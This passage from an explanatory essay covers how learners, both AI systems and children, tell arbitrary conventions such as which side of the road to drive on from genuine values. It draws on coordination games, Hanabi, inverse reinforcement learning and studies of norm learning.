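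Symmetry can also leave players with more than one plan to choose from. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes two players who choose between two equivalent levers twice, and lose a point whenever they fail to match. If they match in the first round, both could repeat their choices in the second, or both could switch. Each plan treats the levers alike, so Other-Play accepts either, and the players will fail to match if one repeats and the other switches.

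### Three traffic rules

The choice of which side of the road to drive on is nearly symmetric. If left and right were swapped for every driver, car and road sign, everyone would be as safe as before. The symmetry breaks if the cars stay the same. Before Sweden switched to driving on the right, cars built for right-hand traffic made overtaking harder when driving on the left, so the two sides were not quite equivalent. Under a strict test, the choice would therefore not be arbitrary. Real games are rarely exactly symmetric, so anyone applying the test to traffic has to decide how big a difference to ignore.

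A local norm for following distance can be partly arbitrary, but only within limits set by reaction times and brakes. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 30 metres a second. A driver who takes a second to react has some margin with a gap of two seconds, or 60 metres, and very little with a gap of half a second, so exchanging the two gaps changes who gets hurt. Between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, the choice matters little, and the best gap depends partly on other drivers, who may cut into a gap longer than they are used to.

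Some priority rules at junctions are more arbitrary than others. Where two similar roads cross, "give way to the car on your right" could be replaced by "give way to the car on your left". The situation would be the same for drivers if everyone also switched the side they drive on. If they kept to the same side, the swap would make a small difference, because where traffic keeps right, a car from the right crosses in the far lane and a car from the left in the near one. Giving a busy road priority over a farm track has no equally good alternative, because reversing the rule would make hundreds of cars wait for one.

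An agent that recognises a choice as arbitrary still has to decide how to act. In the plain driving game, drivers using Other-Play match at most half the time. If they could also creep past each other at walking pace for a payoff of 0.8, Other-Play would have them do so at every meeting. That is sensible for strangers with no convention to observe, but a driver arriving in Britain can see which side everyone uses, and other methods learn a group's existing convention from such evidence.

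### A written test for language models

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) turns the symmetry test into written instructions for language models that have not trained together. Under these instructions, a model must reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To do this, it checks whether a different but equivalent signalling code could replace the one it is using, and whether the players could swap the roles it has given them. Since most actions rely on some convention, the model also has to judge whether that convention is arbitrary or essential.

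The researchers used nine small games, with tasks such as matching levers, passing each other in a narrow tunnel, and crossing a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it too long. In the game they studied most closely, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. Bob may guess which animal it is. A correct guess earns them 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, but they have never agreed which signal means cat. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees them a net gain of 5. If each player picks a code at random, they agree half the time and average 0 points, so removing the wall is better.

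Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was inherently preferable, then switched the light on for a cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog and called this the natural convention. When the researchers told models that their partner was a copy of themselves, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. It then switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

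Models that wrote whole strategies as programs had similar trouble. Their programs averaged 9.75 points when playing both roles, but −0.51 when paired with programs from other models. Some programs chose a code by alphabetical order, which varies between languages. In English "cat" comes before "dog", but in German *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Adding the written test raised the average for programs from different models to 4.46.

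The test helped less with GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which chose their moves one at a time and had high failure rates in seven of the nine games even with copies of themselves. The instructions reduced failures in five games for GPT-5.2 and six for Grok. Newer models did not reliably do better at the wall game. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11 per cent of the time.

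Avoiding arbitrary conventions also has drawbacks. In a ten-round game of the same kind, players can establish a code early and use it in later rounds. GPT-5.2 averaged about 83 points without the instructions and exactly 50 with them, because it took the safe option in every round. Hayler and colleagues consider this excessive caution better than relying on a code that the partner may not share. On a road, however, the same caution can cause a standstill. Their tunnel game reproduces an incident in which two Waymo driverless cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other go first, when one of them had to take the arbitrary role of leader.

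### The convention gap

We can also detect a convention by how much better people do than the literal content of their messages would allow. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) uses Hanabi to measure this, because a computer can use the hints and visible cards alone to calculate the exact chance that playing a card will fail. The convention gap is the average of these chances over many plays, minus the share of plays that actually fail.

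For example, suppose hints have told a player that her card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack needs a 2 and the blue stack needs a 4. After she rules out the cards she can see, eight possibilities remain, and three would fit: one red 2 and two blue 4s. The literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If only 12.5 per cent of many such plays failed, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

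*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) compared human players with five levels of AI agent. Level 1 agents learned to take a partner's past actions literally, and agents at each later level learned to interpret them as the actions of an agent one level below. The gap was about 26 points for people, while for agents it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The 9,017 human plays came from a website whose community teaches a system of conventions, so casual players might have a smaller gap.

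Most of the level 5 gap came from people playing a card immediately after a partner named its colour. Based on the literal information alone, 41.1 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8 per cent did. People also used a convention that was rare among the agents, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another. When people played a card that had received no hints immediately after a colour hint about a different card, 69.6 per cent of the plays should have failed based on the literal information, but only 5.7 per cent did.

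Fukushima and Puphal call the link between a positive gap and conventions "an interpretation, not a definition". If the shuffle is fair and players use only what they have seen and heard, a lasting gap shows that their partners' choices conveyed more than the literal hints. But a partner who prefers to point out playable cards would also produce a gap. That habit has an obvious purpose, so the gap alone cannot show that the players share an arbitrary code.

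The size of the gap doesn't measure skill. The human players had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged fewer points a game (18.52 compared with 24.16). The gap also doesn't show how much a particular convention matters to the score. When the researchers blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap, one at a time, the losses added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, probably because agents could no longer replace one convention with another.

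Applying the method to traffic would require a similar literal baseline. A flash of headlights might mean "go ahead" in one place and "I'm not stopping" in another. The baseline would be the chance of a collision for a driver who treats the flash as meaningless, which nobody can calculate exactly.

### Arbitrary rules can still matter

None of these measures captures moral importance. The choice of which side of the road to drive on scores a full bit, yet a driver who ignores the local rule can kill someone. *Convention for One* discusses the choice of a knife over a fork for slicing bread, which people copy because the knife works better. That choice would score close to 0, as would avoiding pedestrians, but cutting bread badly wrongs nobody. A car could therefore have an accurate score for every rule it had learned and still have no way to identify which ones protect people.

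## Why can the same corrections fit both a convention and a value?

A learner usually turns corrections into a reward function, which describes numerically what the learner, or the person it learns from, is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. When the driving supervisor says "keep right", she doesn't say how much she cares about the right-hand side for its own sake and how much about matching other drivers. The learner has to estimate each amount, but where everyone drives on the right, keeping right always serves both aims.

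### From a push to a number

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model of how a robot can learn from being pushed. The model treats a push as evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong objective. Most earlier robots treated a push as a disturbance, so they gave way and then returned to their original path.

The robot scores a path by measuring its features, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. For a robot carrying coffee, the features might be the length of the path, the cup's height above the table and its distance from the person. The person knows the right weights, and the robot estimates them.

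1. The robot plans the path that scores best under its current weights.
2. When a person pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to work out the path she wants.
3. It assumes that her path scores higher than its own under her true weights.
4. It compares the features of the two paths and adjusts the weights.
5. It plans again with the new weights.

The rule for step 4 is:

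new weight = old weight + *α* × (feature on her path − feature on the robot's path)

Here *α* sets how fast the robot learns. If a push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot increases the weight on being close to the table. In an experiment, ten people spent less time and effort correcting a robot arm that used this method than one that returned to its original plan.

A push often changes more than the person intends. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table may also pull it towards herself, and the robot then learns that she wants it nearer to her. To reduce this problem, a second version of the rule updates only the feature that changed most. In simulations, a person who made this kind of error corrected the robot in 3.56 time steps on average with the second version, compared with 5.24 with the first.

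Suppose the supervised car uses the first version of the rule with two features, the share of a trip it spends on the right and the share it spends on the side other drivers use. Both weights start at 0. The car is about to spend 60 per cent of a trip on the right, and the supervisor raises this to 100 per cent. Because everyone else keeps right, both features rise by 0.4, so if *α* is 1, both weights rise by 0.4. Later corrections also raise them equally. In Britain, where other drivers keep left, driving on the right would score the first weight and driving on the left the second, so the two sides would score the same however many corrections the car has had. The second version of the rule doesn't help, because neither feature changed more than the other. A programmer could break the tie by starting one weight higher than the other, but the car's choice of side in Britain would then depend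 on the programmer's guess.

### When people step in

Newer methods also learn from when people step in. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) assumes that a person compares the value of her own action with the value of the action she expects from the robot, and takes over if the difference is worth the effort. The model allows for some randomness. With the effort set at 1, she takes over about 84 per cent of the time when her action is worth 2 more than the one she expects from the robot, and about 31 per cent of the time when it is worth only 0.5 more.

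In this model, leaving the robot alone is also evidence. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes it as implicit positive feedback, provided that the person is present and able to step in. A supervisor who sits quietly while the car keeps right is therefore signaling approval, but her silence is no better than her corrections for telling which of the two possible reasons she has for approving.

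Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, make a weaker assumption, that the person finds the corrected movement more acceptable than the one it replaced, though not necessarily ideal. One version of their method also assumes that she thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before she stepped in. They tested these ideas on 876 corrections that 120 people gave a robot arm. Comparing the corrected movement with the planned one worked well for inferring the person's goal, while the robot's behaviour before the correction was more useful for predicting when she would step in. They relied on these two tests because nobody can observe a person's values directly. A car could pass similar tests on right-driving roads by predicting where its supervisor wants it and when she will grab the wheel, without learning her reasons.

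Corrections can also be poor guides to what works. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. The score measured task progress, so a correction made for another reason, such as gentler handling, would have scored as a mistake. People's corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, although both usually succeeded. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is because the tasks had several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person who corrects a left-hand grasp to a right-hand one may be imposing an arbitrary choice without realising it.

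*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends recording why an operator took control each time. An operator who takes over from a robot washing a cup may want to stop it from dropping the cup, reposition the cup or finish the wash, and the robot learns something different from each. Few driving logs are likely to record whether a supervisor wanted the car on the right-hand side or on the same side as everyone else.

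### One sum and two unknowns

Suppose a driver gains *c* from driving on the same side as others and *v* from driving on the right, whatever the others do.

| | Payoff from keeping right | Payoff from keeping left | Advantage of keeping right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Others keep right** | *c* + *v* | 0 | *c* + *v* |
| **Others keep left** | *v* | *c* | *v* − *c* |

Where others keep right, her corrections depend only on the sum *c* + *v*. If the sum is 4, all the drivers below would give the same corrections there.

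| Driver | *c* | *v* | Advantage of right where others keep right | Advantage of right where others keep left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wants to match | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Slightly prefers the right | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4 | −3.6 |
| Only wants to be on the right | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Would rather everyone kept left | 6 | −2 | 4 | −8 |

The last driver is like a Swede who voted against switching to driving on the right but obeyed the new rule. The third driver would keep to the right even in Britain, and so would drive into oncoming traffic.

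A learner can estimate the size of an advantage if people choose better options more often but not always. In a common model of such choices, the probability of driving on the right is 1/(1 + e^(−*D*)), where *D* is the advantage of the right over the left. With an advantage of 4, the driver chooses the right 98.2 per cent of the time, and with an advantage of −3.6, she chooses it 2.7 per cent of the time. More corrections from the same country let the learner estimate the 4 more precisely, but it still can't divide the 4 into *c* and *v*. Finding out how much someone would have to pay the driver to drive on the left wouldn't help either, because that amount would also be 4.

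Identifiability is whether unlimited data of the available kind could single out one explanation. Here the data identify *c* + *v* but give no information about *v* − *c*, which the car needs in places where others keep left.

### Adding a second country

Now suppose that the learner also receives corrections from a left-driving country, where it estimates the advantage of keeping right at −3.6. It has two equations:

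*c* + *v* = 4

*v* − *c* = −3.6

Adding the two equations gives 2*v* = 0.4, so *v* = 0.2. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2*c* = 7.6, so *c* = 3.8. The supervisors care almost entirely about matching other drivers. The remaining 0.2 might come from something like having a car built for right-hand traffic.

For cyclists, let *c* be the gain from passing them as other drivers do and *v* the gain from leaving a wide gap whatever others do. Drivers usually leave a wide gap in the first country and squeeze past in the second, but the supervisors' corrections give a wide gap an advantage of 4 in both countries. The equations are now *c* + *v* = 4 and *v* − *c* = 4, so *c* = 0 and *v* = 4. The supervisors want cyclists to have room even where other drivers don't give it.

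If people always chose the better option, their corrections would show only whether each advantage was positive or negative. The learner couldn't calculate *c* and *v*, but it could tell that matching matters more for the side of the road and that the gap itself matters more for cyclists. That would be enough to act correctly in both countries.

The two places need not have opposite habits. If a share *p* of drivers keep right and a driver meets them at random, keeping right has an average advantage of *v* + *c*(2*p* − 1). Any two places with different values of *p* give two equations, which are enough to estimate *v* and *c*. For sides of the road, *p* is nearly always 0 or 1, but the share of drivers who leave cyclists a wide gap could be anywhere in between. The estimates are less reliable if the two shares are close. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the two measured advantages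 changes the estimate of *c* by only 0.05 if the shares are 0 and 100 per cent, but by 0.5 if they are 80 and 90 per cent.

The same problem occurs on a tabletop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tried to teach a simulated robot arm to avoid a laptop that had a cup beside it. Corrections to the arm's path moved it away from both objects, and none of the four models they tested learned that only the laptop mattered. When they instead kept the path fixed and moved the laptop, one model learned roughly the right preference, two learned to avoid too wide an area and one failed. They made the training examples themselves, so it is unclear how well this would work with ordinary users. Someone training a car can't move a country's traffic to the other side of the road, so they have to find or simulate a place where people already drive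 on that side.

### What the two equations take for granted

The calculation assumes that *v* is the same in both countries. If it differs, there are three unknowns and only two equations. For sides of the road, *c* could be 0, with *v* at 4 in the first country and −3.6 in the second. People would then just like the side they grew up with. For cyclists, *c* could be 3, with *v* at 1 in the first country and 7 in the second. Drivers in the first country would then leave room mostly because others do. Adding more countries doesn't solve this, because each adds one equation and its own unknown *v*.

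Watching the same people in both conditions makes the assumption more plausible. A driver who takes the ferry from France to England probably has the same values when she gets off. Sweden's switch to driving on the right was an even better case, since almost the whole country changed sides within a day.

Supervisors in the two countries must also be equally consistent. Suppose those in the second country have the same preferences but are less attentive, so the learner measures their advantage as −1.8 instead of −3.6. It would then estimate *v* at 1.1 and *c* at 2.9, and the supervisors would seem to prefer the right much more than they do.

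If both countries have the same habit, corrections from the second only repeat the first equation. A car could receive corrections from fifty countries where drivers stop at red, and every one would give only the sum *c* + *v*. The same would happen with cyclists if drivers left them a wide gap in every country in the training data. So the reason behind a rule is hardest to establish when everybody follows it. A learner that took agreement across countries as proof of a value would wrongly conclude that using red for stop is a value.

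A driver may also care about obeying the law, so let *l* be what obeying it is worth to them. Each country requires drivers to use the side that others there use, so the equations become *c* + *l* + *v* = 4 and *v* − *c* − *l* = −3.6. The estimate of *v* is still 0.2, but the 3.8 is now *c* + *l*. With cyclists, the law can distort the estimate of *v* instead. If both countries require a wide gap by law, the 4 that looked like concern for cyclists is really *v* + *l*, and some of it may be fear of a fine. Fear of blame would have the same effect if people in both countries blamed drivers for passing too closely, and so would a company manual that told supervisors everywhere to insist on a wide gap.

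Even a correct value of *c* doesn't show why drivers want to match. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that a utility function, which only records how much someone values each outcome, can't represent valuing one thing for the sake of another. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated to avoid flu, but a learner watching her may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

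Drivers match the side of the road others use mainly to avoid collisions. If driving on the wrong side raises the chance of a collision by 3.8 percentage points, and avoiding a collision is worth 100 units, then matching is worth 3.8 units. On an empty road, matching is worth almost nothing beyond keeping the driver within the law. A learner that had stored the 3.8 as a fixed preference for conformity would predict that drivers care just as much about matching on an empty road. De Font-Reaulx proposes modelling how people think one outcome leads to another, so that a learner can infer some of their values from their other values. The proposal fits the driving case well, but it rests on an argument and a formula and has not been tested in an experiment.

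The learner can also ask the supervisor for her reason. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare two examples, such as mushrooms, and to say which features mattered. Their program then swapped the values of the features people hadn't mentioned and assumed the preference would stay the same. Suppose the supervisor prefers a car that keeps right with the traffic to one that keeps left against it, and says that only matching the traffic matters. Swapping the sides gives the learner the comparison it would have seen in Britain, where a car that keeps left with the traffic is better than one that keeps right against it.

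Peng and colleagues found that such answers helped a program learn people's preferences from fewer comparisons, without significantly increasing the effort of giving feedback. But the usefulness of the extra comparison depends on the supervisor's reason. A supervisor who sincerely believes that the right side is the only proper one would say that the side matters, and the program would never create the British case.

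### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Similar ambiguities affect inverse reinforcement learning in general. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions under which a given behavior is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every behavior is then equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the set of feasible reward functions, which avoids committing to one too early. For the supervisor, that set would contain every pair of *c* and *v* that adds up to 4.

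Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They offer a way round this for problems with entropy regularisation, which gives an agent some credit for keeping its choices random. This regularisation produces graded choices like those used earlier to measure an advantage of 4. A driver who always kept right would show only that the advantage was positive.

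Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding 10 to every payoff or doubling them all doesn't change which action is best. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh called this kind of ambiguity representational unidentifiability and distinguished it from experimental unidentifiability, which a learner can remove by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments. The uncertainty about *c* and *v* is experimental if the supervisors' preferences stay the same, because a country with different traffic is a different environment.

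Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a third kind, which more environments can't remove. They separate a person's reward function from her planner, which is whatever turns her wishes into actions, including her biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the actions, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce them. Three odd explanations always fit:

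- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these actions regardless.
- She wants to perform exactly these actions, and her planner picks whatever is most rewarding at each moment.
- She wants to avoid exactly these actions, and her planner always picks whatever she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these odd explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the odd explanations need hardly anything more. A realistic account of what she wants and where she goes wrong would be longer. Reversing both her wishes and her planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the true one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program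 length depends on the programming language. They conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them.

In the driving example, the reversed explanation gives *c* = −3.8 and *v* = −0.2. Under this explanation, the driver hates matching other people and does whatever she likes least. Nobody would take this seriously, and ruling it out requires only the modest assumption that people don't systematically work against their own wishes.

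Habit is a more realistic problem. Suppose a driver who has just arrived in Britain drifts to the right one time in ten, purely from habit. If a learner assumes she does this by choice, the choice formula gives an advantage of about −2.2, and the learner estimates *v* at 0.9 instead of 0.2, mistaking part of her habit for a preference. To avoid this, the learner would need to know how habits affect driving, which it can't work out from her choices without already knowing what she wants.

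Inverse game theory similarly works with groups, looking for payoffs that would make an observed pattern an equilibrium. Everyone keeping right is an equilibrium as long as *c* + *v* is at least 0 for each driver, so all four drivers in the earlier table could be part of it. If drivers with the same payoffs keep right in one country and left in another, *c* must be at least the absolute value of *v*. This fits a convention, but doesn't show how much larger *c* is.

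An equilibrium also can't reveal payoffs that don't depend on the driver's own action. For example, if she gained an extra 5 whenever an oncoming driver gave way, her own best action would not change. So her driving would not show whether she wants other people to conform, which Lewis's fourth condition for a convention requires. The supervisor's corrections are better evidence on this point because they are about somebody else's driving.

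### Lasting rewards in changing tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that helps the same person with one task after another. They split her reward into a task reward, which the learner knows, and a lasting reward, which she brings to every task and the learner doesn't know. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for completing a parallel park, while the lasting reward includes courtesy to pedestrians and other vehicles. A car that knew only the task reward might park neatly but block in other cars.

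One task is never enough to identify the lasting reward, but a learner that can choose its tasks finds it quickly. Suppose that a situation has a lasting reward somewhere between −1 and 1, and that the person can stay in it or leave for one with a reward of 0. If she stays, its reward is at least 0. The learner then adds a task penalty of 0.5 for staying, and if she still stays, the reward is at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, so seven are enough to find the reward to within 0.01. The learner can test every situation at the same time, so more situations don't require more demonstrations.

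A car on the road has to take tasks as they come. In the second version of the problem, the learner proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the plan falls short by more than a tolerance *ε*. The learner keeps track of all the lasting rewards that are still possible, using a region shaped like an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions, and acts as if the one at the centre were correct. Each mistake lets it discard half the region. It then draws the smallest such shape around the rest, which, with two unknown weights, is at least 15 per cent smaller than before. With *d* unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, the total number of mistakes is at most

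2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/*ε*)

For two weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes, and for ten weights it is just over 1,000. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the worst-case number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to *d* log(1/*ε*).

This guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks, but it gives no information about when the mistakes will happen. On a right-driving road, a car that keeps right is on the right and matches the traffic, while one that keeps left does neither, so demonstrations there can't separate the two weights. Amin and colleagues describe the general problem that if every available option is equal in some respect, the learner may never find out how much that respect matters. After years in France, a car could have stopped making mistakes without learning anything about *v* − *c*. It would make its next mistake after crossing to Britain,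 and a head-on collision there would count as only one of the 48 mistakes the guarantee allows.

The proof also assumes that the person always demonstrates the best behaviour and that her lasting reward never changes. The first assumption looks doubtful because people's corrections in Q-OIL often scored no better than the robot's own actions. Whether the second holds depends on how the designer describes the tasks. "Keep right" isn't part of the known task reward, because nobody has told the car about the convention, and it can't be part of the lasting reward if it stops applying at the border.

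A designer could avoid this by including other drivers' movements in the description of each task. The lasting reward could then be for avoiding collisions, and the car would work out which side to use in each country. If the description leaves other drivers out, the only lasting reward that fits the French corrections is a preference for the right. Demonstrations in Britain would contradict that preference, so no single lasting reward would fit both countries and the limit on mistakes would no longer apply.

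## How do people tell a local rule from a universal one?

Children learn rules from much the same kind of evidence as the supervised car. Parents seldom explain where a rule applies, and they usually express the rule itself as a "no!" or a "don't!". Yet most people grow up knowing that they mustn't hit anyone anywhere, but that they have to take their shoes off only in some houses.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) studied how people work out whom a rule covers when they have seen only a few violations and nobody has told them who is exempt. They call a rule parochial if it applies only to some groups, and inclusive if it applies to everyone. A parochial rule need not involve hostility to outsiders. For example, a shop's rule against taking money from the till applies to customers but not to cashiers.

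### Four violations on an island

In the first experiment, 480 adults read about an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, "This is against the rule". That group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the island's inhabitants, depending on the version a participant saw. Participants then judged whether other ribbon-wearers, including a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, were also breaking the rule. A second round used hats instead of ribbons.

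| Violators' group as a share of the island | Applied the rule to another member of that group | Applied it to the other group | Applied it to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 83% | 71% | 72% |

People became more willing to extend the rule to the other group as the violators' group grew. When they put the rule in their own words, the share who stated it for everyone, as in "no hats allowed", rose from 30 per cent on the first island to 78 per cent on the last. Both groups dressed alike throughout, so participants must have been responding to how common the violators' group was.

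They were also more willing to apply the rule to the visitor than to the island's other group. This may be because members of the other group had worn ribbons in plain view and nobody had objected, while the visitor had only just arrived.

### The size principle

On the island where Glerks are a 20 per cent minority, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons. If the rule against ribbons applies only to Glerks, there are 7 violators, and the chance of picking a particular one at random is 1/7. If it applies to everyone, there are 35 violators and the chance is 1/35. Picking a particular Glerk is therefore five times as likely under the narrow rule, and picking four Glerks in a row is 5⁴, or 625, times as likely. If the rule applied to everyone, we would expect at least one of the four to be a Hibble.

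With an 80 per cent majority, the same four violations favour the narrow rule by only 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. This is the size principle: the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples gains on its rivals with each new example. If *s* is the group's share of the population and *n* is the number of violations, Bayes' rule gives

odds of an inclusive rule afterwards = odds beforehand × *sⁿ*

The odds beforehand are called the prior. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (2020), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir calculated the result for priors of up to 200 to 1 in favour of an inclusive rule. The table compares some priors with people's answers.

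| Violators' group | Chance of an inclusive rule, prior 1:1 | Prior 10:1 | Prior 200:1 | People who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 24% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 38% | 93% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 80% | 99% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 91% | 99.5% | 71% |

A learner needs some prior in favour of broad rules. Otherwise it would always prefer the narrowest rule that fits and conclude that the rule covers only the four individuals it has seen. Partington and colleagues infer from the gap between the second column and the last that people do lean towards broad rules.

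However, no single prior fits all four answers. Matching the 28 per cent answer takes a prior of about 240 to 1, while matching the 48 per cent answer takes little more than 2 to 1. People's answers shifted in the right direction with the evidence, but by much less than the formula implies.

Doubts about the sampling could explain some of this. According to the 2020 paper, the formula assumes that violations are drawn independently and at random from all those the rule covers. Suppose a participant thinks there is an even chance that whoever made the video had decided to film only Glerks. Four Glerk violations are then about twice as likely under the narrow rule as under the inclusive one, instead of 625 times as likely. Starting from equal odds, this participant would give the inclusive rule a chance of 33, 35, 41 and 50 per cent on the four islands. These figures are closer to people's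 answers than any column in the table, though the one for the last island is still much too low. The experiment can't show whether people doubted the sampling or expected rules to be broad.

The assumption fails for the supervised car because its supervisor works in one country, so all her corrections will come from there whether her rules are local or universal. Suppose that country has 2 per cent of the world's drivers. If the car treated her corrections as a random sample of the world's, it would conclude after four of them that the rule was local, at odds of more than six million to one. It would reach the same conclusion about her rule on cyclists as about keeping right.

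The size principle is more useful for differences within the traffic she sees. If a fifth of the vehicles around her are lorries, the lorries all use the same lane as the cars, and she objects only to lorries, the rule probably applies only to lorries.

### Younger children apply rules to everyone

The second experiment in *Rational learners and parochial norms* used the 20 and 80 per cent islands with 120 children aged five to eight. The seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like adults. They applied the rule to everybody, including the visitor, in 24 per cent of usable trials when the violators came from the small group and 55 per cent when they came from the large one. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 62 and 58 per cent, so the evidence hardly affected their judgments.

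The younger children may have noticed more than these judgments suggest. When children of all ages put the rule into words, 45 per cent of the usable answers described a parochial rule on the 20 per cent island, compared with 31 per cent on the other island. Even the younger group showed some of this sensitivity. The researchers discarded 22 per cent of trials because the child had not applied the rule even to another member of the violators' group.

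The rules were about ribbons and hats, which are harmless, and the participants were outsiders with nothing at stake. People may start from different priors when a rule concerns injury or applies to them.

### Groups, single examples and consensus

Many psychologists think people tie norms to groups automatically, regardless of the statistical evidence. Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about two made-up groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who ate different kinds of berries. Most children between 3 and 12 said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, although nobody had mentioned a rule. One evolutionary explanation is that people who readily picked up their own group's habits coordinated better with its other members.

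The island experiment shows that an automatic link can't be the whole explanation, since participants would then have given the same answers on every island. But it doesn't refute Roberts, because the two groups in his studies behave differently and the experimenter says so in general terms. In the island experiment, the islanders dress alike and the only clue is who gets told off.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. They have usually compared children's answers with random guessing, but a child who has heard only that Hibbles do something has some evidence for a narrow rule and should choose it more often than chance. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, reanalysed 40 results from 1,369 children by comparing their answers with what the evidence made most probable. The children showed no bias towards narrow rules beyond what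 the evidence supported, and if anything leaned towards broad ones. The same three researchers proposed the statistical account, so it would be worth having another team repeat the reanalysis.

Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children as young as three can also infer a norm from a single demonstration. One violation from a 20 per cent minority favours a narrow rule by only 5 to 1, so in such cases the child's conclusion depends mostly on their prior. That prior seems to depend on what the rule is about. Work by Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello suggests that children apply moral norms across groups but treat conventional ones as binding only the group that has them.

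Adults, too, infer norms from behaviour that nobody has corrected. *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people watched small groups of cartoon characters, some of which moved in a straight line. Beforehand, participants put the chance that the group had a norm of moving this way at about a half. Their estimate fell below a half when a quarter of the characters did so and rose above it when three-quarters did. The researchers also concluded that people can infer a norm without first inferring what the characters want.

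Agreement between groups is another clue that a rule is universal. Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols argued in 2020 that consensus is evidence that a claim is true for everyone, and found that people treat it that way. The reasoning is sound if people reached their views separately, because a rule that depended on local circumstances would probably differ between groups. But countries that copied a rule from one another provide little more evidence than one country would.

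### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

One can learn how far a rule reaches by asking people about hypothetical cases, instead of inferring it from who gets corrected. The psychologist Elliot Turiel began doing this with children in the 1970s. The leading theories then, from Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, held that young children see all rules alike, as things adults impose and enforce. Turiel suspected that children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones at a much younger age than Piaget and Kohlberg thought.

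The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the resulting test. The researcher tells a short story about someone breaking a rule, then asks questions like those below, shown with typical answers.

| Question | Hitting another child | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
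| Would it be wrong at a school in another country? | Yes | No |
| Why was it wrong? | It hurt someone | It isn't what people do here |

By age four, most children give clearly different answers to the two kinds of story. Researchers have found this pattern in children of several nationalities and religions, and in autistic children. These findings were strong evidence against the idea that young children see only one kind of rule.

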